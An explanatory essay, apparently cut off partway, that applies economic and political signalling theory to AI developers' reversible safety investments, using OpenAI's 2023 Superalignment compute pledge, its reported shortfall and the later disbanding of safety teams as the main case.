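# Reversible safety investments and what disbanded safety teams signal

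## Why spending on safety is read as a signal

A safety investment is staff, computing power or money that an AI developer assigns to making its AI systems safe. Developers publicise these investments, and outsiders who must judge a company, such as job candidates, officials and competitors, treat them as evidence that it takes the risks of its technology seriously. Economists call this a signal, meaning an observable action that people use to judge a quality they cannot observe. Most safety investments are also reversible, because the company can take back the staff, computing power or money, often without telling anyone. OpenAI is the best-documented case. Between 2023 and 2026 it announced several safety teams, promised a large share of its computing power to the problem one of them worked on, and closed three of the teams.

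### Frontier developers, compute and alignment

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the largest and most powerful AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025, covers companies whose models take more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip) to train, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025).

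Arithmetic on that scale requires compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train, run and study AI models. The legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists growth in compute, better algorithms and larger datasets as causes of recent progress. Compute is also scarce inside each company, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next product at the same time. This is why a promise of compute for safety attracts more attention than a statement of concern.

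Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of today's practice relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it expected this to fail for systems much smarter than humans, because people will not be able to supervise them reliably. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it at scale, which would need a great deal of compute.

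### What outsiders cannot see

How much a company cares about safety comes down to what it would give up when safety and speed conflict. Outsiders can read its research papers, model documentation and executives' speeches, but not its internal budget, which companies do not volunteer. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. Of the five that responded to the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects but no headcount. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and its expert panel graded the companies by judgement, so the grades call for some caution, but whether a company gave a headcount is not a matter of judgement.

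A gap between promise and practice can therefore stay hidden for months. OpenAI made its compute pledge in July 2023. Ten months later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the promised compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work.

### Cheap talk

The simplest way for a company to convey its priorities is to state them. Such statements are cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer that does not. The employer has a demanding job that suits people of high ability and an undemanding job that suits everyone else. If the applicant would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer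 can believe her.

Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance. Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

A company's declaration that it puts safety first usually does not show whether the company is committed, valuing the safety work itself, or opportunistic, valuing only the reputation that the work brings. Both kinds of company would make the declaration. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies and concludes that ethical declarations cannot signal ethical intent unless they reliably go together with ethical conduct among the companies that make them.

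This is a reason to discount the declarations, though perhaps not to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and show that imprecise talk can carry some information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap. A company that hopes to keep its researchers for years has some reason not to oversell the job.

### Spence's degree

When Rayco has no reason to believe Sally, she can do something that a less able applicant would find too expensive to copy. This is the classic answer, given by Spence (1973) in *Job Market Signaling*. His example is education, which in his numbers does not make anyone more productive and only gives employers information about applicants.

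Workers come in two groups. A worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Both can buy education, at a cost that includes time and effort as well as fees. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker half as much, y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least some threshold amount, y*, is worth 2 and that anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Nobody then has a reason to buy any amount except zero or exactly y*, because anything in between or beyond adds cost and no pay. With the threshold at 1.5, the choices look like this:

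| | Pay without the degree | Cost of the degree | Pay with the degree, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Group II | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Group I workers do better without the degree and Group II workers do better with it. The employer hires, watches the new staff work, and finds that the belief was right. Spence calls such a belief self-confirming, and the arrangement can continue indefinitely. Any threshold y* between 1 and 2 would work, not only 1.5, because Group I skips the degree as long as 1 > 2 − y* and Group II gets it as long as 2 − y*/2 > 1.

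If the threshold drops to 0.8, the degree no longer separates the two groups. A Group I worker who buys it now keeps 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 they would get without it, so everybody buys the degree and the employer learns nothing from it. The degree also fails to separate the groups if it costs both the same, however high the price, because everyone then faces the same choice and makes it the same way. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for people who have the quality in question.

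In general, copying the signal must cost the wrong kind of sender more than they gain from it. At a threshold of 1.5, a member of Group I who copied the signal would gain 1, because their pay would rise from 1 to 2, but copying would cost them 1.5. The signal must also remain worth sending for the right kind of sender, so the threshold has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Economists call this outcome separating because the two kinds of sender behave differently.

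### The same condition for a safety team

Two developers that reserve the same thousand chips for safety research pay about the same bill, so the spending can distinguish them only if they get different returns from it. Likewise, a degree that cost everyone the same would reveal nothing about its holders if they all got the same return. Spence notes that education may bring returns other than pay and that an analyst should add them to the reward. A committed firm gets such a return from safety spending because it wants the research done.

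A safety investment costs a firm C and gives it a reputation for safety worth B. A committed firm also values the research itself at V. An opportunistic firm invests only if B is larger than C, while a committed firm invests if B + V is larger than C. Observers can therefore use the investment to tell the two apart only when C lies between B and B + V.

Filters that stop a chatbot from producing dangerous or embarrassing answers help to sell the chatbot, so even an opportunistic firm will pay for them. Research on controlling systems that do not exist yet has much less commercial return, so it is better evidence that a firm is not merely opportunistic. The Future of Life Institute asked developers to distinguish these two kinds of work in its survey. Z.ai counted only one team, its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety. OpenAI drew a similar line in 2023, when it described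 its new alignment team as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

As B grows because recruits, journalists and officials reward safety spending more generously, firms gain more by copying it, and an investment that once separated the two kinds of firm stops doing so. Rosenstock calls this worry gamification, in which companies that know what role a signal plays have a reason to produce the signal without the substance. Rosenstock also observes that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success, which in the terms used here means that C has risen above B + V. At that point even a committed firm does not invest, so the absence of a large safety team does not prove indifference.

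Spence's model fits AI companies imperfectly. He assumed many job applicants, each of whom appears too rarely to bother building a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few and make announcements year after year. This should make their promises more credible, since a company that breaks one is less likely to be believed the next time. But that only works if outsiders can tell when a promise has been broken. Spence's employer sees how a new worker performs, whereas outsiders seldom get an equivalent look inside an AI company.

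Safety spending can be a signal even if the company doesn't intend it as one. Spence's student may study for reasons unrelated to employers, but employers still learn something from the degree. Rosenstock likewise treats every visible act of a company as a possible signal, whatever the company meant by it. OpenAI may have set up its alignment team purely to do alignment research, but observers would still have drawn conclusions about OpenAI.

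### Who is watching

The reputation B combines how different people act once they believe the signal. Rosenstock names AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as receivers. Investors are receivers too, and it helps to separate the workers a company wants to hire from those it already employs.

Recruits were the most obvious audience for OpenAI's signal in 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* was partly a job advertisement, inviting successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. A researcher who believes such an appeal turns down another offer and may spend years working on alignment at that company.

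Current staff who believe the signal stay, and they are more likely to keep their disagreements internal. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Unlike the signal's other audiences, Leike and his colleagues would soon find out whether the team received the compute.

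Regulators who trust a company's own safety efforts may require less of it. After California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, the legislature turned to SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as very light-touch and as relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Because such a law depends on what companies disclose, a misleading impression of a company's safety efforts does more damage than it would under a law that prescribed safety measures.

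A developer has less to fear from investing in safety if it believes its rivals' safety investments are real. Rosenstock describes safe development as a collective action problem, in which even a well-meaning company cannot bear the burden of better practices alone, and suggests that signals of cooperative intent could help to solve it. Recent statements from AI companies fit this description. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made this conditional on other leading companies stopping at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify.

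Investors may respond well or badly to safety spending. A working safety team lowers the chance of a scandal or lawsuit, but it also uses chips that could be earning money, so shareholders who believe a large compute pledge might reasonably value the company less. If they do, the pledge costs the company more, which gives everyone else more reason to find it convincing.

The public decides which products to use and how much regulation to demand from politicians, usually based on the shortest version of a story. For example, the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that OpenAI's new project would use a fifth of its compute power, but OpenAI had limited that share to compute it had "secured to date".

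### Four teams at OpenAI

Most of the evidence on what later happens to such signals comes from four OpenAI teams. Describing two of them requires the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fortune defines as a single AI system as smart as any person.

- Superalignment, which Leike led with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, began in July 2023 with the goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans.
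- AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company itself and the wider world were prepared for AGI.
- Mission Alignment worked to make employees and the public understand OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
- Preparedness, which OpenAI still named among its safety subteams in the 2026 survey, tests models for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

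OpenAI has since dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. The graduate in Spence's example cannot reverse an investment in this way, because the time and effort are spent before the employer makes an offer and cannot be recovered after the graduate gets the job. A company can move safety researchers to a product team and chips to a training run whenever it likes. By then, the recruits it attracted have already signed, and the law it hoped to soften may have passed. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals by what the sender would lose by backing down, and sorts the mechanisms into tying hands, sunk costs, instalment costs and reducible costs. For most safety teams, it is far from obvious what the company would lose by disbanding them, or whether it would lose anything, so it is unclear how much the investment proves.

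## How the option to withdraw weakens the signal

Unlike Spence's graduate, a company that announces a safety team still has most of the spending ahead of it and can stop. Political scientists have studied this problem closely because governments face it too when they try to convince each other that they will carry out threats or keep promises.

### Four kinds of signalling cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment believable. The leader can sink costs, by immediately spending money on something like mobilising troops, or tie hands, by creating audience costs, the punishment that domestic audiences such as voters will inflict if the leader does not follow through. A leader bears sunk costs whatever happens next, but audience costs only after backing down.

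Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two properties allow four combinations, but the literature had covered only two. Quek named the others instalment costs and reducible costs.

An instalment cost is a fixed cost that comes due after the sender sends the signal. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year.

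A sender incurs a reducible cost at the start but can recover some of it later by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, pays for them now but suffers smaller losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

Most real signals mix several of these costs. Mobilising troops costs money at once, but Quek observes that it also creates audience costs unless the government does it in perfect secrecy.

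Quek also separates instalment costs that the sender cannot escape from those that it can. The sender will keep paying if a physical structure cannot come down quickly, or if dismantling it costs more than maintaining it. In other cases the sender might stop, and the signal may need tied hands to support it, because something other than the instalments has to make stopping expensive.

### The four costs applied to AI

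*Decoding Intentions* (2023), the CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies Quek's list to AI. It is written mainly for policymakers, and most of its examples are things governments would do or require. It classes public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Instalment costs include the continuing work of verifying AI systems and accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is a reducible cost.

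The brief emphasizes what the sender loses by backing down, which fits tied hands better than the other three. A pure sunk cost is the same whether or not the sender backs down, so it gives the sender no new reason to continue, though it can still show what the sender cares about.

In one of the brief's case studies, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner class the revenue it gave up as an instalment cost. Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time, just as a company can end a safety team. But a chatbot release is public, whereas few people notice when a company takes chips away from a research group.

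CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. A president who abandons a public threat may face angry voters, whereas a company's customers may never have known about a research programme it abandons.

### Where a safety team fits

A safety team involves all four types of cost, in very unequal amounts.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the bill? | Quek's example | Nearest equivalent in a safety team |
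|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Immediately | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | Recruitment fees |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | Audience costs of a public threat | Criticism for breaking a published pledge |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base | Salaries and compute every quarter |
| Reducible cost | Immediately | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping it | Bomb shelters | Research tools that repay their cost only if the research continues |

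Most of a safety team's cost is salaries and compute, so it mostly resembles an instalment cost that the company can stop paying. Leaving a nuclear base is expensive because the weapons and personnel have to be moved, and Quek treats that expense as irrevocable. A company, by contrast, can close a safety team by giving the researchers new managers.

Reserved compute is even easier to take back, because the chips keep their value for other work. A company that breaks its promise can train a product on them, whereas bomb shelters benefit a government that follows through. Quek mentions an inverse form of reducible cost, which makes following through more expensive and so lowers credibility, but leaves it for others to study. A compute pledge comes close to this, particularly when chips are scarce and their value elsewhere is rising.

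### A four-year team in numbers

Suppose a company announces a safety team that it will fund for four years, or 16 quarters. The announcement brings it a reputation worth 100, in arbitrary units. The whole benefit arrives during the first three quarters, as recruits sign and officials make up their minds, and a company that closes the team before then forfeits all of it.

The team costs 20 a quarter. An opportunistic firm gets no value from the research, while a committed firm values it at 15 a quarter, so its net cost is 5. Over 16 quarters, the net cost would be 320 for the opportunistic firm and 80 for the committed firm. Only the committed firm gains by announcing the team, so the announcement is a credible signal of commitment.

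Now suppose the firms can withdraw early. The exit cost is what a firm expects to lose by withdrawing, including the chance that outsiders notice, and here it is 15. The opportunistic firm can fund the team in full for three quarters, which costs 60, and then withdraw, for a total cost of 75. Since it gains 100, it now copies the announcement.

The firm can do better by under-delivering, or giving the team less than it promised while the team still exists. If it delivers a fifth of the promised resources, it pays 4 a quarter. After three quarters it has spent 12, and the exit cost brings the total to 27. Rosenstock uses "fakeability" to mean how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action it stands for.

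| What the opportunistic firm does | Running cost | Exit cost | Total | Gain after a benefit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the team fully for 16 quarters | 320 | 0 | 320 | −220 |
| Funds it fully and leaves after 3 | 60 | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| Delivers a fifth and leaves after 3 | 12 | 15 | 27 | 73 |
| Delivers a fifth for all 16 quarters | 64 | 0 | 64 | 36 |

### The exit cost that restores the signal

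Copying stops paying when the running cost and the exit cost together exceed the benefit. Write B for the benefit, r for what the firm spends before it leaves, and X for the exit cost. The signal works again when

X > B − r

With full delivery, r is 60, so the exit cost must be above 40. If the firm delivers only a fifth, r is 12 and the exit cost must be above 88. A firm that cheats on the amount has less money in the project when it leaves, so the penalty for leaving has to be larger.

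Even an exit cost above 88 leaves a gap, shown in the last row of the table. A firm can avoid the exit cost by keeping a token team for the full four years, for which it pays 64. This becomes the cheaper way to copy once the exit cost passes 52. The gap closes only if the firm also expects to lose more than 36 from under-delivering, which requires that somebody outside can find out how much the team is receiving.

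The committed firm can withdraw too. After three quarters it has paid a net 15 and has 65 still to pay. If its reputation is already secure and withdrawing costs less than 65, it saves money by withdrawing. So with an exit cost of 50 and full delivery, observers could correctly infer that any firm that announces the team is committed, but the team would still not last four years.

This is the difference between a signal and a commitment. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, researchers often confused the two until Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A signal helps observers judge what a firm is like now, while a commitment changes its later incentives. Recruits who plan to spend four years on a problem need both. A committed firm might still keep funding the team for other reasons. It may value keeping its word, or it may value the research at more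 than 20 a quarter, in which case it would fund the team even without public praise.

### What observers do about it

Outsiders who foresee an early exit will give less credit for the announcement, so the benefit of announcing shrinks. Suppose there are 60 committed developers and 60 opportunistic ones, and the value of an announcement is proportional to the share of announcers who are committed, reaching 100 if all of them are. All the committed developers announce.

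If no opportunistic firm copied the committed firms, the announcement would be worth 100 and copying would be profitable. If all 60 opportunistic firms copied, the announcement would be worth 50, less than the 75 that a fully funded three-quarter team costs, and copying would lose money. In equilibrium, 20 of them copy. Sixty of the 80 announcers are then committed, so the announcement is worth 75 and an opportunistic firm does equally well whether it copies or not. When firms can get away with delivering a fifth, copying costs only 27, so all 60 copy and the announcement is worth 50.

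The discount also hurts committed firms. A firm that intends to fund the team for four years pays 80, so it loses 5 if the announcement is worth 75 and 30 if it is worth 50. It would do better to announce nothing, or to announce and leave early like the copiers. As committed firms drop out, opportunists make up a larger share of the remaining announcers, and outsiders have reason to discount the next announcement further. Recruits may also ask for better terms if they expect the team to last nine months rather than four years.

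This assumes that outsiders reason carefully about the sender's incentives, and the best evidence on whether people do so comes from Quek's experiments. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine that Country X threatens Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each participant read that X's signal involved one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

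| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High instalment costs added only 0.35 to the rating, and the difference from no cost was not statistically significant. Quek writes in the abstract that every mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high, but for instalment costs this rests on a marginal difference between the high and low levels. The wording also favoured the signal, since participants read that X "will pay" the instalments and were given no reason to fear it would stop. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, and that in real cases a sender who might not pay would face a further "commitment discount".

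For every type except reducible costs, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, because it shows that the sender could have spent more and chose not to. A token safety team might have the same effect on anyone who knows it is a token. But a fictional border dispute is very different from a choice between two job offers, and participants knew exactly how much X was paying, while people who read a company's announcement usually don't know how much the company is spending.

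### Why secrecy matters

An exit cost depends heavily on the chance that anyone discovers the withdrawal. Suppose a publicly known withdrawal would do 60 worth of damage to the firm's reputation, and the firm puts the chance of discovery at one in four. Its expected loss is then 15, the figure used above. If discovery were certain, the exit cost would be 60, which is above the 40 that restores the signal under full delivery. The chance of discovery has to be at least two thirds for the exit cost to reach 40.

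If nobody outside the firm notices that the team was disbanded, the exit cost falls almost to zero. Some researchers still resign, others lose faith in management, and somebody has to hand over unfinished work. But the opportunistic firm pays little more than the 60 or 12 it spent while the team was running.

A company can hide under-delivery more easily than the closure of a safety team. When it dissolves a team, the members get new job titles or leave, and friends and journalists eventually hear about it. A team that receives less than it was promised still has its name, leaders and web page. A firm that wants its chips back with the least risk to its reputation will therefore prefer to withhold resources from a team before closing it. The staff will know, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs for speaking up. OpenAI's shortfall took ten months to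 reach the press.

Secrecy also hurts a committed firm, which cannot easily prove that it has kept its promise. In the tenth quarter its fully funded team may look just like a rival's token team, and outsiders will discount both. The firm could publish its compute figures, but these would also reveal something to rivals about its plans for its next model. CSET lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signalling, and this is a good example. A refusal to publish the figures is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, even though it makes it easier for the firm to withdraw.

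### If all spending is reversible, does anything signal?

Past safety spending can be evidence even though any company can stop future spending. A company that cancels next quarter's compute still cannot recover the compute that a safety experiment used last quarter. Money already spent is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and it counts as evidence to the extent that an opportunistic firm would have been unwilling to spend it.

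In the model, an opportunistic firm that fully funds its team spends 100 over five quarters, which is as much as it could gain. It has no reason to continue that long, because it has received the full benefit after three. If observers could see full funding continue into a second year, they would therefore have good evidence that the firm was committed, even with no exit cost. If the team received only a fifth of the promised resources, spending would take 25 quarters to reach 100, which is longer than the programme lasts. There is very little evidence of commitment on the day of the announcement, and it builds up as the firm spends money.

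The size of the benefit also matters. If the reputation had been worth 50 instead of 100, three fully funded quarters would have cost the opportunistic firm more than it gained, and it would not have copied. So a small team that attracts no press coverage can be better evidence than a famous one, provided somebody can see it.

A company also cannot take back published research. Once a method is public, other laboratories can use it whether or not the team that found it still exists. Publications also help outsiders estimate the resources the team received, since some experiments require a great deal of compute. This estimate is imperfect because papers appear months after the work and a firm can produce papers that require few resources.

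The jobs that recruits turned down are also gone, but that loss falls on the recruits rather than the firm, so it is evidence about what the recruits believed. Their decision to join is informative to everyone else if they questioned the company closely and saw its budgets before signing, but it adds nothing if they relied on the same announcement as the public. Their losses may still raise the exit cost a little, since people who gave up good offers for a team that closed have a reason to complain.

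### Where the model is too simple

Real firms lie between the model's two types, so the exit cost of 40 looks too low. A firm that values the research at 1 a quarter pays a net 19 a quarter. Three quarters plus an exit cost of 41 come to 98, which is low enough that the firm still announces. An exit cost just above 40 therefore excludes only firms that place no value on the research. If no firm could leave early, only those that value the research at more than 13.75 a quarter would announce. Keeping out every firm below that level when early exit is possible would require an exit cost of about 81, even with full delivery.

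The model also gives both firms the same benefit, which may overstate the signal's strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Quek's four costs to the harder problem of how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It considers a restrained state and an aggressive one, each trying to avoid a preventive attack while it develops the technology. The aggressive state gains more from being left alone because it plans to dominate its rivals afterwards. It would therefore accept any sunk or instalment cost that the restrained state would, so neither kind of cost can separate them.

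Companies are in a better position, because a committed firm benefits from the research and so pays less for the same signal. But an opportunistic firm may also have more to gain from being trusted, for example because it might want to prevent a regulation that would restrict it more than a careful competitor. If the reputation is worth 150 to the opportunistic firm, the exit cost needed under full delivery rises from 40 to 90.

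The signal also assumes that a firm's type is fixed. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem, and show that even a small chance of change can undo a credible signal. Let p be the probability that a restrained state later turns aggressive, V the loss its rival would then suffer, and c the rival's loss from attacking now. The rival holds back only if p is no larger than c/V. If it would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it will attack when the chance that the restrained state will change is above one in ten, however sincere that state is today.

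Companies can change faster than states. Suppose a committed firm has a 5 percent chance each quarter of losing its commitment, because of a new chief executive, a new investor or a rival's successful product. The chance that it remains committed for four years, or 16 quarters, is 0.95^16, or about 44 percent. Even observers who judged the firm's present intentions perfectly would be right to think that the programme probably won't last that long.

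Costs are also uncertain, both for the firm and for outsiders. The committed firm's net cost of 5 is the small difference between the team's cost and the research's value. If scarce chips push the team's cost from 20 to 30 a quarter, the net cost triples to 15. Over the 13 quarters that remain after the third, the firm's total net cost would be 195 instead of 65, and it might well withdraw without having changed its mind about safety. Outsiders don't know any of these figures, so they can't work out the exit cost that would make a particular announcement trustworthy. They can still tell that it has to be higher when the publicity is greater, the early spending is smaller, or the funding is harder to check.

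Finally, the model treats a company as one person. The executive who announces a team, the researchers who lead it and the manager who allocates chips may be different people with different priorities. The executive gets most of the credit at the launch. If the manager later moves the chips to a product, the manager gets a faster release while the whole company shares the damage to its reputation, so the manager's exit cost can be far smaller than the company's. A recruit who interviews with the team's leaders can learn a lot about their sincerity but very little about how the company will allocate chips two years later.

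## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. The pledge gave recruits something more definite to go on than the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. But it was hard to check, even for the researchers who relied on it, because OpenAI apparently never settled what the 20 percent was a share of or when the team would get it.

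### What OpenAI promised

The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips it bought or rented later did not count. But a company can secure chips years before it can use them by contracting for a cloud provider's future capacity. OpenAI may have meant a fifth of the chips it was running that summer, or a fifth of everything it had under contract, which could have been much more.

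The four years match the time OpenAI gave itself to solve the problem, but it set no schedule for providing the compute within that period. It could spread the compute evenly or keep most of it for the last year. So until July 2027, OpenAI can say it still intends to deliver the rest.

OpenAI later disputed who the compute was for. The announcement did not give the Superalignment team an exclusive claim to it. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment. It was still natural to think that the compute belonged to the team, because the announcement's opening sentence presented the two as parts of one effort. The compute's purpose was narrow, since OpenAI listed the safety of its current models, along with risks like misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate work.

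OpenAI named nobody to check that it kept the pledge and promised no reports on it. It did say in a footnote that solving the problem would include giving the machine-learning and safety community convincing evidence that it was solved. Outsiders would therefore have some say in whether the research had succeeded, but no way to find out how much compute had gone into it.

Most of these limits disappeared as the news spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept one of them, describing the pledge as a share of "today's secured computing power". In an opinion piece for The Information, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of its compute to the team and did not mention a cut-off date. Even Leike, who led the team and had signed the announcement, shortened the pledge to "20% of compute" when he praised it publicly.

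### What the team received

The fullest account of what followed is Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published on 21 May 2024, a few days after OpenAI closed the team.

According to Kahn's half-dozen sources, OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and gave Superalignment far less than a fifth. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn's requests for comment.

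The team still had some compute, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the boardroom fight may have made it worse but did not cause it.

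All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (shares they had already earned) or both. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back this equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge whether any of them had a grievance or saw the budgets directly.

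After resigning, Leike wrote on X, under his own name, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His post supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't show how large it was. OODA Loop, summarising another press report from the week Leike resigned, cites a team member who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so this may not be separate evidence.

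The refusals are hard to interpret because managers presumably turn down many teams, and Kahn does not report how often other groups had requests rejected. The low regular budget is better evidence, since OpenAI had promised a specific amount of compute and none of the sources thought the team had come close to getting it.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions or immediately respond to Quartz, which repeated his findings. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did reply to Leike on X, thanking him and describing an approach to safety. Although OpenAI had promised the compute for work on future models, this approach, in Kahn's summary, relied much more on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe.

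### How much is a fifth?

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It might also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

The difference is large when a company is growing quickly. Let S be the amount of computing that OpenAI's mid-2023 chips could do in a year. Suppose it uses S in the first year of the pledge and then doubles its compute every year, to 2S, 4S and 8S, for a total of 15S. The growth rate is made up, but it shows how far apart the readings are:

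| What the team and its problem get | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of the 15S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of S a year, then the rest | 0.01S | 0.01S | 0.01S | 0.17S | 0.2S | 1.3% |
| 5 percent of S every year | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.2S | 1.3% |
| 20 percent of S every year | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.8S | 5.3% |
| 20 percent of all compute | 0.2S | 0.4S | 0.8S | 1.6S | 3S | 20% |

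A fifth of all compute is 3S, fifteen times as much as a fifth of S. Someone who skimmed the news in 2023 could have taken the pledge to mean either amount. Even if OpenAI used the same amount, S, every year, the total would be 4S, and a fifth of that would be 0.8S, four times as much as 0.2S.

The phrase "secured to date" rules out the reading of 20 percent of all compute, unless OpenAI had already contracted for most of the compute it would use in the next four years. The other three readings fit the announcement. A promise of 5 percent of S a year would fall from 5 percent of the company's total compute to 0.6 percent, because the promised amount would stay the same while the total grew.

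This affects what Kahn's report can prove. The team lasted about ten months, all in the first year. If OpenAI had meant either 20 percent of S every year or 20 percent of all compute, work on the team's problem should have received 0.2S a year from the start. If the sources' account is accurate, the team got far less, and there is no sign that the rest went to other teams working on the same problem.

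If OpenAI meant to deliver 5 percent of S a year, about 4 percent of S was due by May 2024. If it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, less than 1 percent was due, and the team could have been severely short of chips while the company remained on schedule. The sources don't include a figure for what the team received, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was behind.

A schedule like that would have made little sense for the research. A sensible plan might well have needed more compute later, once there was an automated alignment researcher to run. But OpenAI would presumably have explained such a plan to the people running the project, and Kahn's source said the team was never told.

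The vagueness also reduced the compute needed to send the signal. Recruits and journalists who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute gave it credit for 3S, while the pledge as written could have required only 0.2S. In the earlier model, this has the same effect as delivering a fifteenth of what the audience expects, except that the company hasn't broken its word. OpenAI would have benefited even if nobody there intended the ambiguity.

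### Altman's restatement

On 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. A footnote cited both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's report.

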